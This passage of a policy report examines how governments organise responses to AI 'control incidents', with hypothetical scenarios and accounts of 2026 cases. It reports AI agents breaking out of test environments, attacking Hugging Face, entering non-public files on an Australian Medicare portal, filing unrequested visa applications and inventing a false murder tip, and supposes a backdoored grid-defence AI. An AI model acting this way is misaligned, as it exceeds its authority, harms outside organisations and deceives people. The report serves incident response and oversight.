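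*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) fills part of this gap. It gives AI developers guidance on control incidents, in which an AI agent breaches limits on what it may do. These limits can be implicit, so an action can count as a control incident even if the company had not foreseen and forbidden that exact action. The guidance also covers "near-misses", events that could easily have become control incidents.

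Because "cyber incident" refers to the target and "control incident" to the source, the same event can be both, either or neither:

| Event | Cyber incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal a company's AI model | Yes | No |
| An agent breaks into another company without instructions | Yes | Yes |
| An agent with a valid login makes payments that nobody authorised | Probably not | Yes |
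| A chatbot helps a terrorist to grow a virus | No | No |

The chatbot falls outside both definitions because nobody broke into a computer and the chatbot did what its user asked. An agency could prepare for both kinds of incident and still have no plan for one of the most frightening uses of AI.

### An AI-enabled attack on a power grid

On a January evening, a hostile group uses AI to find and exploit weaknesses in the controllers that run electricity substations, cutting off power to two million people.

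In August 2026, the NSA and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to scout Siemens industrial controllers (ExecutiveGov, *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats*, 2026). The attackers had disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. Without needing a new AI organisation, the agencies advised operators to install security patches, isolate the controllers from the internet where possible and watch for suspicious activity.

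The electricity company would notice the attack first and could call the FBI, CISA or the Energy Department. Under PPD-41, the first federal agency to learn of it must quickly alert the others. They would form a coordination group, and would have to do so if Homeland Security had listed the company's network as critical enough.

The FBI would then look for the attackers. CISA would help the company remove them and would warn other companies that use the same controllers, while the intelligence agencies checked whether a foreign government was involved. The Energy Department would advise on the grid, and the company's engineers would restore power, if necessary by operating substation equipment by hand. FEMA and state agencies would supply generators and open heated shelters.

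The FBI would lead the investigation, CISA the technical help and FEMA the relief, but no agency would lead the whole response. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes the people and organisations that protect American infrastructure as a community that is "more concept than organization". The lack of an overall leader could slow decisions during the attack, but the same problem would arise if the attackers had not used AI.

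It becomes unclear who is responsible when responders have to deal with the AI itself. If the attackers are using an American company's model, the FBI can ask the company to close their accounts and hand over its records. But if they run a downloaded model on their own computers, neither the FBI nor a dedicated AI body could cut them off this way, because there is no account to close.

Somebody would also have to judge whether the AI could find a way around each new defence. CAISSI is an obvious choice. PPD-41 does not mention it because the directive is years older than the centre, but the coordination group can invite any agency it needs. CAISSI may not have a duty officer to contact during a blackout, so it would be better to agree on its role beforehand.

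Existing agencies could handle this emergency about as well as they could handle any large attack on the grid. A dedicated AI agency would add some technical advice, but most of the response would not need it.

### AI help in making a pathogen

Staff at an AI company discover that a customer has spent three weeks asking their chatbot how to grow and spread a dangerous virus. The chatbot has answered most of his questions.

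If the company calls the FBI, the bureau would clearly lead the criminal investigation. It already investigates suspected biological weapons plots, and its agents can search the man's home and question him. But somebody also has to find out whether the chatbot's advice would work. That takes virologists and people who know how to test the model, and they work for different agencies. If the advice would work, other customers may already have asked for it, and rival chatbots may give it too.

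Existing plans give little help with that wider danger. PPD-41 does not clearly apply, since no computer is at risk, and NIST has not decided whether to write its guidance on misuse. The FBI can arrest one customer, but checking every leading model for the same weakness is not normally its job. CAISI could do the testing, but neither it nor the FBI has a clear duty to decide whether the company should withdraw its chatbot in the meantime. The Federation of American Scientists proposed an early-warning system for this stage.

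If the man releases the virus before anyone notices, most of the response would be familiar. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead the medical response, and its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would track cases and advise hospitals. The FBI would investigate the crime. Under a 2003 presidential directive, the Secretary of Homeland Security coordinates the wider federal response to major domestic incidents, though Trump's 2025 order put that directive under review.

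If a man uses a chatbot to help him cause a disease outbreak, the doctors treating the patients do not need to understand language models. But his conversations with the chatbot may show which strain he used and how he altered it, which could save days of laboratory work. The AI company is unlikely to know which health official to call, and the official may not think to ask for the conversations. A short entry in the existing outbreak plan, with a telephone number for each large AI company, would make it much easier for officials to get them.

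In this scenario, embedding works much better after the outbreak than before it, but an AI specialist could do the most good in the first few hours after the company's call, when there is still a chance that nobody will fall ill.

### Unauthorised payments without a break-in

Thousands of businesses use the same AI agent to pay their suppliers. On the last Friday of the month, the agent starts paying invoices twice and sending money to firms that have delivered nothing. Every payment comes from a valid login and passes the bank's security checks.

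The October guidance gives "unauthorized financial transactions" as an example of a control incident outside the cyber domain. An agent that makes such payments has broken its operators' rules without hacking into any system. A lawyer might argue that PPD-41 applies because the payments damaged the integrity of financial information, but the records would be accurate, since the agent did make the payments.

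The banks would probably notice first and suspect fraud. The FBI could look for a fraudster and CISA for an intruder, but neither would find one. The Treasury is the natural lead because it is the federal agency responsible for protecting the financial sector. It could work with the Federal Reserve and the bank regulators to keep payments moving.

Even so, the Treasury deals mainly with financial firms, and the banks are working properly. The fault lies with a software supplier that bank regulators may not supervise. The businesses losing money include builders, supermarkets and hospitals, each with a different federal department to call.

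The October guidance sets out a reporting route for such an incident. National Law Review explains that a company should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, including firms that were not its final target. Legally required reports, which can include reports to CISA and the police, come before the voluntary report to CAISSI and the NSA. The voluntary report should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, because a report about a hacked system may leave that out.

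It makes sense for companies to file legally required reports before writing to a testing centre, so that they don't miss a legal deadline, but they already have many such reports to file. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 48 regulations that require companies to report cyber incidents, according to Mondaq's *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens As CIRCIA Rules Loom*. In July 2026 CISA was still completing another set of reporting rules under a 2022 law. Companies told the GAO that they struggled to send similar information to several agencies within short deadlines, and that the paperwork took resources away from dealing with incidents.

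The payment failure could have the opposite problem, because many of those regulations may not apply if it does not count as a cyber incident. CAISSI would then depend on a voluntary report. The guidance is written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, although it says some practices may apply to companies that use them. A builder whose agent has paid twice for the same bricks is unlikely to have read it. The security executive who criticised the guidance in TechRadar similarly complains that it is not aimed at the outside organisations that agents reached in 2026, none of which was training or evaluating an agent at the time. His company sells security services, but he is right about whom the guidance addresses.

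None of the ten practices puts an agency in charge of the government's response. By Friday afternoon, CAISSI may be able to explain what the agent is doing, and the Treasury may know how much money has moved. Someone still has to decide to press the supplier to stop the agent everywhere, knowing that many businesses will then miss wage and bill payments. No existing plan clearly assigns that decision to anyone. The same gap exists in the insulin shortage, where the health department takes the Treasury's role.

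The White House could close much of this gap without a new agency. It could name the department responsible for each industry as the lead for AI failures there, and make CAISI the technical adviser to all of them. The Treasury would then lead on payments and the health department on hospitals. A failure that hit payments and hospitals at once would still need someone above both departments to set priorities, as any large emergency does.

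### The condition of the host agencies

Embedding AI emergency work in existing agencies depends on those agencies having enough staff to do it. This is a serious problem at CISA, which had about 3,300 staff in January 2025 and 2,389 in December, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts*.

More people left during a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security in early 2026. About 40 per cent of CISA's workforce stayed on duty, without normal pay. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*, the acting director, Nick Andersen, told Congress that six highly technical specialists had resigned in a single day. He also said CISA had paused or cut back most of its planning and its work with industry. In the grid scenario, CISA would rely on that work to know which other electricity companies to warn.

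The administration has since partly changed direction. Its 2027 budget proposal would cut another 867 positions and $385 million, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. Mother Jones puts the proposed cut at $700 million. But in June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he wanted to recruit about 600 people. By late November CISA had added more than 200 staff and expected over 400 more in the coming months, according to a White House statement in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. If they all arrive, CISA will have replaced many of the people it lost, but not their experience.

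CISA's leadership is also unsettled. The agency has not had a Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. At his hearing in November 2026, Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, would not commit to asking for more staff. CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing* reported that Democrats, who will control the new Congress in January, called him unfit for the job. The same week, the White House replaced the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, who coordinated cybersecurity policy. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* quoted a person familiar with the change as saying that Trump thought Cairncross lacked the credentials.

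FEMA's future role is uncertain. In a 2025 order, Trump said that states, local governments and individuals should play a larger part in preparedness, and he told officials to take account of a council he had created to assess FEMA. Local control helps in a wildfire because local people know the roads and the residents. It helps less when one faulty AI agent affects every state and few counties have anyone who can read its logs.

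Some agencies responsible for particular industries are also less prepared than the case for relying on them implies. The GAO reported in November 2026 that neither the Food and Drug Administration nor the Department of Agriculture had run or supported a cyber exercise for the food industry, though both were required to. MeriTalk's *GAO Urges USDA and FDA to Step Up Food Sector Cyber Preparedness* adds that the Agriculture Department's homeland security office had nobody working full time on its duty to protect the sector. If an AI failure spoiled refrigerated food across the country, the two agencies would therefore have to respond without having practised for even an ordinary cyberattack on the industry.

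These weaknesses are a good reason not to give CISA many AI duties without more staff and money, but a weaker reason to create a separate AI agency. A separate agency would still need CISA to warn electricity companies and FEMA to deliver generators, so it could not make up for their shortages. Its budget would depend on the same president and Congress, and its recruits could face the same delays in getting security clearance. In September 2026, about 250 people CISA wanted to hire were still waiting for clearance.

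## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about the response?

In 2026, AI agents from two American companies acted on other organisations' computers in ways nobody had asked for, and governments in two countries had to respond. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and broke into an Australian government website, while Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications to the US State Department. All three cases probably count as control incidents. None was an AI emergency, because none injured anyone or stopped an essential service. But their dates show how long news of a misbehaving agent took to reach someone who could act on it, whereas the invented scenarios rely on guesses.

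### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company then missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

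Hugging Face itself caught and contained a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it had told law enforcement agencies but did not know whose agent it was. The attack had started on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

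OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported. According to Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), the company found out when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. So for at least four days, investigators did not know who the attacker was, while OpenAI held the records that could identify it.

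Law enforcement agencies seem to have been the first public bodies to hear about the attack. It is not publicly known whether the FBI and CISA took on their usual roles under PPD-41, or whether anyone formed a coordination group. Such a group would have had little left to coordinate, since Hugging Face had contained the attack before announcing it.

In August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the attack on Hugging Face but not the warning signs in the weeks before it, so the public depends mainly on OpenAI's account of its own mistakes for information about those signs.

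### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an experimental OpenAI agent got into non-public files on an Australian statistics portal while researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The portal belongs to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and mainly serves researchers. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

The company discovered the break-in only because it searched its old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Much more is known about the aftermath than in the other cases, because the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes those documents and is the source for most of the dates below.

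| Date in 2026 | Days since the break-in | Who knew or acted |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 0 | The agent enters the portal and nobody notices |
| 12 August | 55 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date |
| 10 September | 84 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | 85 | Services Australia's cybersecurity staff find the email |
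| 15 September | 89 | They confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and take the portal offline |
| 17 September | 91 | The agency briefs the responsible minister's advisers |
| 19 September | 93 | The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of it |
| 24 September | 98 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

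OpenAI sent the first notice at 2.42am to an address for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and began testing the claim after the weekend. Once they had confirmed it, they moved quickly, telling ASD, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, at 5.26pm and closing the portal at 6pm.

Services Australia led the response, with technical help from ASD. Its staff rated the impact as "low" and followed their ordinary cybersecurity procedures. Information Age's account of the nine days after the email mentions no emergency plan, which is unsurprising because the incident threatened nobody's health or money.

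Australia's AI Safety Institute had opened early in 2026, but nobody consulted it during those nine days. On 19 September someone in the minister's office asked Garrett McDonald, the agency's security chief, whether he had involved the institute. He said he had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying the breach, limiting the damage and looking for intruders. The official suggested briefing the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The official seems to have worried more about how the delay would look than about what the institute could contribute.

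Members of parliament questioned OpenAI at a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had waited to inform people because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He now thought it better to inform people early, even with partial information. He also agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and was checking its agents' tests as far back as November 2025.

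The Prime Minister's department led a separate review with Services Australia, ASD, the cyber coordinator and the AI Safety Institute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was that officials consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, for "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents. Another was that the agencies responsible for national crisis plans examine how AI could affect the hazards in those plans and propose changes by the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

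Australia's government also plans a new AI safety regulator, which could penalise companies that do not notify it "rapidly" of cyber incidents. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the necessary legislation should reach parliament in 2027. Australia is therefore choosing to combine a new body to regulate companies with changes to existing emergency plans.

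Defence Minister Richard Marles said the review had found that Australia's cyber agencies were among the best in the world. The government has not published the full review, so outsiders cannot check whether the reviewers considered that news of the breach took nine days to reach the cyber coordinator.

### The visa applications

Anthropic's test agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's real website. The company had not meant to file any, and the department processed none of them.

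Sources disagree on when the agents submitted the visa applications. According to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), a State Department official said the agents submitted 19 in August 2025 and one in May 2026. MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, puts all 20 between May and August 2026. The oldest application had therefore gone unreported for about five months, or more than a year if the official's date is right.

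Anthropic began reviewing its test records in July 2026, starting with cybersecurity tests and later widening the search to milder incidents. It told federal officials about the applications on 8 October, apparently starting with the State Department. The Super Intelligence Force, then four days old, publicly took the lead. The next day it warned AI companies that notifying the government and repairing any harm was "not optional", but it did not specify a penalty for failing to do so. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and head of the task force, later said that it had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations fix their systems and to prevent a repeat.

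The task force is very unlikely to have been following a rehearsed plan. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, a week after Anthropic's call. At that meeting it also agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on AI risk, including "model control and accountability".

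In a related incident on 18 July, another Anthropic model invented a tip about an unsolved murder and submitted it to a website that collected information about the case. A spam filter stopped the tip before Philadelphia's homicide detectives could see it. Anthropic discovered the false tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

Anthropic took nine days to tell police in Philadelphia about a false lead in a murder case. The day before it did so, Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company would notify Australian authorities of any misbehaving agent "within a matter of days, or sooner".

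### How long the companies took

The delay in each case includes the time the company took to notice what its agent had done and the time it then took to tell anyone.

| Incident | Company found out | Company told those affected | Days from event to notice | Days from discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 or 21 July | 9 or 10 | 1 at most |
| Medicare portal | By 12 August | 10 September | 84 | At least 29 |
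| False murder tip | 28 September | 7 October | 81 | 9 |
| Visa applications | Unclear | 8 October | Disputed | Unclear |

OpenAI identified itself fastest to Hugging Face, the only victim that already knew about the attack and had announced it. Services Australia had noticed nothing, so OpenAI could delay telling it without being questioned.

These figures may understate the usual delay because they include only incidents that companies eventually found and disclosed. If Anthropic had limited its search to cybersecurity tests, the State Department might still not know about the visa applications.

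### Which parts of the response failed

Detection was the weakest part of the response. OpenAI missed the warning signs before July, and both companies found the remaining incidents by searching old records. The public bodies did no better. Services Australia did not notice an intruder in its own portal, and there is no sign that the State Department recognised the visa applications as an AI company's tests. That would have been difficult, since an incomplete form from an AI agent may look much like one from a confused traveller.

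OpenAI was slow in its assessment and delayed its warning while it looked for more facts. Services Australia was quicker, but it assessed the break-in mainly as a hack. Its staff checked whether the agent had taken personal data and whether it still had access. Those were sensible priorities, but the checks didn't show whether the same kind of agent was getting into other government websites. The AI Safety Institute could have helped answer that question.

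Responders had little trouble deciding what to do and doing it, but these incidents barely tested them on either. Closing a statistics portal inconveniences some researchers, whereas switching off an agent that hospitals use to order medicines could harm patients. In Australia, one agency ran the portal and one company ran the agent involved, so nobody had to choose between victims or settle a dispute over who was in charge. A government could therefore handle these incidents perfectly and still fail badly in a real emergency.

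Managing the announcement took priority over informing the public. On 18 September McDonald said he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without both sides' agreement, and Australians learned of it six days later. The delay probably did little harm in this case, because there was nothing patients needed to do in response. Australia's cyber agency has also published an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, with advice on reducing the danger, but other organisations could have used that advice in June.

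The companies learned from the first incident before governments did. OpenAI found the Medicare case through a search it ran after the Hugging Face attack, and it has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Governments depended on the companies for this information, so they could not begin their own reviews until the companies had finished part of theirs.

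### Would a duty to report have been enough?

In the Medicare case, the AI Safety Institute heard of the break-in 93 days after it happened. For the first 55 days, OpenAI had not recorded the incident. For the next 29, it knew but told nobody in the Australian government. Government staff were responsible for the last nine days of delay. Even a perfectly organised emergency body could therefore have saved at most those nine days if it relied on companies to report incidents.

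A duty to report would have saved more time. If OpenAI had been required to report the incident within 72 hours of recording it, Australia would have known by 15 August, at least 26 days earlier than it did. No such duty applied. Both companies told the Australian parliament that they would welcome one and conceded that reporting was currently at their discretion, according to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

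The duty would have to cover incidents as mild as these. New York's law might not cover them, because an incident in which an agent reads files on a statistics portal and hurts nobody may fall below its thresholds for harm. The Australian recommendation is broader, since "misaligned behaviour" could include filling in a visa form without permission.

However, a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened the first 55 days. It could discourage companies from looking, because a company that never searches its records has nothing to report. Searching is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, which used about 7,000 specialised chips to process about 50 petabytes of data. Australia may reduce the temptation not to look by giving companies some protection from penalties if they report on time, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce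 mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. To shorten the wait before discovery, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents, or let an outside body inspect their records.

### Would an expert contact have heard sooner?

The case for a dedicated body is that companies might have told it earlier. OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox for tips from the public, and Kwon said that in future the company would go through "all the right channels" so that more of the government would know. A company may hesitate to report a finding it only half understands to an agency that will treat it as an ordinary hack. It might be more willing to call an engineer it already knows at a dedicated body, who understands why the finding is incomplete.

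Such a body could also have connected the incidents. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it, an official with a contact at each large AI company could have asked them all that afternoon to check their systems. OpenAI might then have identified its agents before 20 July. The official could also have asked what else the agents had done, and warned other governments to check their websites while OpenAI was still searching its records. OpenAI later sent separate notices to about 100 organisations, and a body that received copies of them all would be more likely than any one organisation to spot a pattern.

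Australia's experience gives some reason for doubt. The country already had an AI Safety Institute, but neither OpenAI nor Services Australia promptly told the institute about the breach. HeadTopics also reported that Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company formally notified the government. Altman may not have known about the breach, but OpenAI clearly had a way to reach senior ministers. Kwon said the company delayed because it wanted more facts, and did not cite uncertainty about whom to call.

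The timing of Anthropic's disclosures could support either view. It contacted federal officials four days after Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, so the new body's prominence may have encouraged it to come forward. But Anthropic had been widening its search for months and told the Philadelphia police the day before, so it may have been ready to disclose the cases anyway.

Judging by these dates, a duty to report and better monitoring by companies would have made more difference than a new body. But the nine-day delay inside the Australian government would matter much more in a fast emergency. If the supplier of the insulin-ordering agent had emailed the same inbox on Friday evening and waited the same 36 hours, officials would not have seen its message until Sunday morning. A phone line that is always staffed would avoid that wait and does not require a new agency. Services Australia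 already had a 24-hour cybersecurity centre, but OpenAI sent its warning to the public inbox.

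## Where should scarce AI experts work?

A phone line that is always staffed helps only if the person who answers can understand the problem or quickly reach someone who can. Few people can work out why an AI agent is misbehaving, and most of them work outside government. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2025), which drew on interviews with officials and outside experts, concluded that the US government did not have enough of these people for a national security crisis involving AI. Governments therefore have to decide whether to keep their experts in one team or spread them among the agencies that handle different kinds of emergency.

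### The case for one team

Specialists who study how AI models behave learn a lot from each other. An engineer who has tested one company's agents can tell a colleague what to look for in another's. A lone specialist in a transport department has nobody to check her interpretation with during an overnight emergency, and she may soon leave for a job where she can work with other AI specialists.

Someone in government also needs to be able to question what AI companies report. The organisations that OpenAI notified about its agents in 2026 probably included few with anyone who could judge its explanation. A team that dealt regularly with every large developer would know which engineer to call and what normal logs look like.

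A central team can also move to whichever danger turns out to matter. Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, notes in its June 2026 paper *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months earlier. It became one of the leading departments after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which raised fears of cyberattacks on banks. If officials had divided the government's specialists among agencies in 2025, they would probably have sent few to the Treasury.

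Dividing a small group also makes it harder to keep someone on duty at all times. The numbers here are illustrative. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and staff take leave and fall ill. Forty specialists in one pool could fill eight posts. If the government splits them equally among five agencies, each gets eight people, enough for one post with three people left over, so the five agencies together fill only five posts.

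Governments with only a few dozen specialists have the most to lose from splitting them up. If each post needs five people, twenty specialists could fill four posts from one pool, but five agencies with four specialists each could not fill any. With 50 specialists, splitting them loses no posts, because each agency has ten people and can fill exactly two. Specialists left without a post can still test models or write plans during the day.

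### The case for spreading experts out

In the insulin shortage, an AI specialist might discover by midnight that the agent is treating insulin as a discontinued product. But she would not know how long patients can safely wait, or what would go wrong on the wards if pharmacists had to order everything by telephone. Someone from the health department would have to tell her, and the two would have to understand each other.

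Officials interviewed for the surge capacity report said that people with deep knowledge of both AI and another field, such as biology, were extremely rare. They can translate between colleagues who each know only one of the two fields. Without a translator, those colleagues would usually need far longer than a crisis lasts to develop a shared technical language.

The report illustrates the problem with an imaginary attack on the power grid. Several regional grid operators use the same AI system to guard their networks against hackers. They begin to suspect that a foreign state has planted a backdoor in it, a hidden behaviour that a particular signal switches on. The system may be concealing an attack, but turning it off would remove their automated defences just as the same state is invading an American ally. AI specialists can search for the backdoor, but only grid engineers can judge whether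 the older defences would hold in the meantime.

Experts also need to earn people's trust before a crisis. A specialist who has worked in a health department for a year knows which official can approve a shutdown, and that official knows whether her warnings tend to be right. A stranger from a central office has neither advantage, and the department may not think to call him. Services Australia dealt with the Medicare break-in for nine days without consulting the country's AI Safety Institute. If one person on the agency's security team had come from the institute, the institute would probably have heard about the break-in on the first day.

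Putting all the experts in one place also exposes them all to a single bad appointment or budget cut. When the US testing centre lost two directors in 2026, the specialists at the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories could carry on working because they belonged to other organisations.

A compromise is to place experts in other teams while keeping them connected to their own field. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, said at a conference in November 2026 that her organisation puts technologists on its policy teams but keeps them in touch with technical peers (MeriTalk, *Experts Urge Faster Hiring and Stronger Support for Government Tech Talent*). A government could similarly employ its AI specialists in one central team and lend a few to the health, energy and finance departments for a year or two. Each loan would take someone off the central team's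 rota, so the arrangement would work better with 40 specialists than with 20.

### Where the American experts are

The United States has spread its AI experts widely, mostly because agencies hired them for non-emergency work. The surge capacity report and Horizon describe five main places where a government official might look for help.

| Organisation | What its experts know | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
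| CAISSI | How to test advanced models, including for cyber and biological dangers | Slightly over 20 staff in 2025, when it was CAISI |
| NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | How to protect AI models and national security networks | Outsiders cannot tell how many experts it has |
| Energy Department's 17 national laboratories | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and AI research on supercomputers | Recruitment is difficult, though shortages seem less severe than elsewhere |
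| Treasury | Banks and payment systems | Little work on AI policy before 2026 |
| CISA | Cyber defence of civilian agencies and infrastructure | Heavy staff losses |

An interviewee for the surge capacity report called CAISI the government's leading group for assessing AI. A team of about 20 could fill four posts around the clock only if it stopped all its other work. Even then, it would have nobody to spare for the departments dealing with the consequences.

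President Trump's executive order of June 2026 made less use of CAISI's experience than it could have. The order assigned the NSA to decide which models need special handling because of their cyber capabilities, and put the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software weaknesses. CAISI's parent agency only had to be consulted on parts of the work, although Horizon noted that the Commerce Department became more central again within weeks. The NSA and CAISI have since competed for some of the same work.

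Brookie, deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues explain in *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* that the order invited companies to give the government access to advanced models for 30 days before their public release. Graham Brookie, a vice president at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thought the policy would be only as effective as the experts and resources behind it. Early access could be very useful in an emergency, because officials would already have tested the model causing trouble. But 30 days is not long for testing if the same few people also have to respond to emergencies.

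The government does not have a complete list of its experts. Agencies often do not know what technical skills other agencies have, according to interviews for the surge capacity report, and nobody keeps a full database of AI security specialists with security clearances. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the Defense Department had trouble identifying its own AI workforce. An official with an urgent question about an AI-designed virus could therefore fail to find the person in government who could answer it. The surge capacity report's first recommendation is that each agency list its specialists, their skills and their clearances. This would cost little and help whichever arrangement the government chose.

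### Why Britain's concentration is not enough

Britain has put much more of its expertise in one place. The budget ratios that the Associated Press and Transformer reported imply that AISI gets between $60 million and $80 million a year, against CAISI's $10 million. AISI also has a much larger staff, even though Britain is a much smaller country.

AISI is therefore better placed to interpret a model's behaviour during an emergency, but its main work is testing and research, and it does not appear to have an operational emergency role. When attackers hit the DWP in November, the department had cyber responders to call. If an AI agent were cancelling insulin orders, somebody in the health department or the Cabinet Office would have to think of calling AISI.

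Britain already brings scientists into crises through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which gathers experts to advise ministers in COBR, as it did throughout the COVID-19 pandemic. AISI staff could join such a group, but a committee that meets to advise ministers is not much help to an engineer who needs to know at midnight whether to cut off an AI agent's access. To help that engineer, AISI would need a duty rota and a place in the call-out plans of the departments likely to need it, neither of which would require moving its experts elsewhere.

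### A reserve of outside experts

Surge capacity is the ability to bring extra qualified people into government within days of a crisis starting. It appeals to governments because they do not have to pay hundreds of specialists all year in case of an emergency. Outside experts are also more likely to have worked with the newest models.

The United States has three main ways to hire such people quickly, according to the surge capacity report, but each has an awkward restriction:

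- Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the government can borrow people from universities and some nonprofits and share the cost, but it cannot borrow them from for-profit companies.
- Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from companies, but not to do work that regular employees already do.
- Special "Schedule A" appointments allow a wider range of work, but the expert's usual employer cannot share the cost.

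All three routes usually take three to six months. In the insulin shortage, the expert would arrive long after the hospitals had restocked.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a national AI reserve corps. Members would keep their normal jobs, but the government would vet them and give them security clearances in advance. They would train together regularly and serve for short periods when called, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The government could also contract with research organisations such as RAND and MITRE, which already have cleared staff, and pay some of their experts to be available at short notice.

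In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to start building such a reserve. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, 120 days to "initiate efforts" to establish an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the reserve will consist of "top non-governmental experts".

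The 120 days ended in early October, and the government does not appear to have announced that the reserve is operating. OPM could have met the deadline without recruiting anyone, because the order required it only to begin. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, is also vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. He is therefore well placed to push the reserve forward if he makes it a priority.

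The reserve's purpose may also be too narrow. Under the memorandum, it will help with "AI national security issues". That would include a foreign attack on the power grid, but perhaps not a software update that stops hospitals from ordering insulin. OPM could avoid an argument about this during an emergency by stating in advance that the reserve can also help with accidents.

OPM's experience with another programme suggests that recruitment will be slow. Tech Force, which it launched in December 2025, brings early-career technologists into government for two years. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reported that OPM had hired roughly 200 people by May but only 10 had started work. By mid-November about 500 had started, half the goal for the first group. That is still a large intake by recent standards, since an earlier federal drive to recruit AI talent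 hired around 250 people in a year, according to LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

A reserve has to complete the slow steps before an emergency, so a six-month delay matters less if no emergency happens in the meantime. But even a fully staffed reserve would take time to assemble, and the surge capacity report aims for people to be mobilised "within days or weeks". The government would still depend on its own staff on Friday night, though reservists could relieve a tired team on Monday or search other hospitals for the same fault.

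### Pay, clearances and conflicts of interest

Leading AI researchers can earn millions of dollars a year, while federal salaries top out well below that. Most Tech Force recruits were to receive between about $130,000 and $195,000, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025). That is generous for a young civil servant but unlikely to draw an experienced researcher away from a leading AI company. A permanent emergency body would have to make up the difference every year, whereas a reserve would need its members for only a few weeks.

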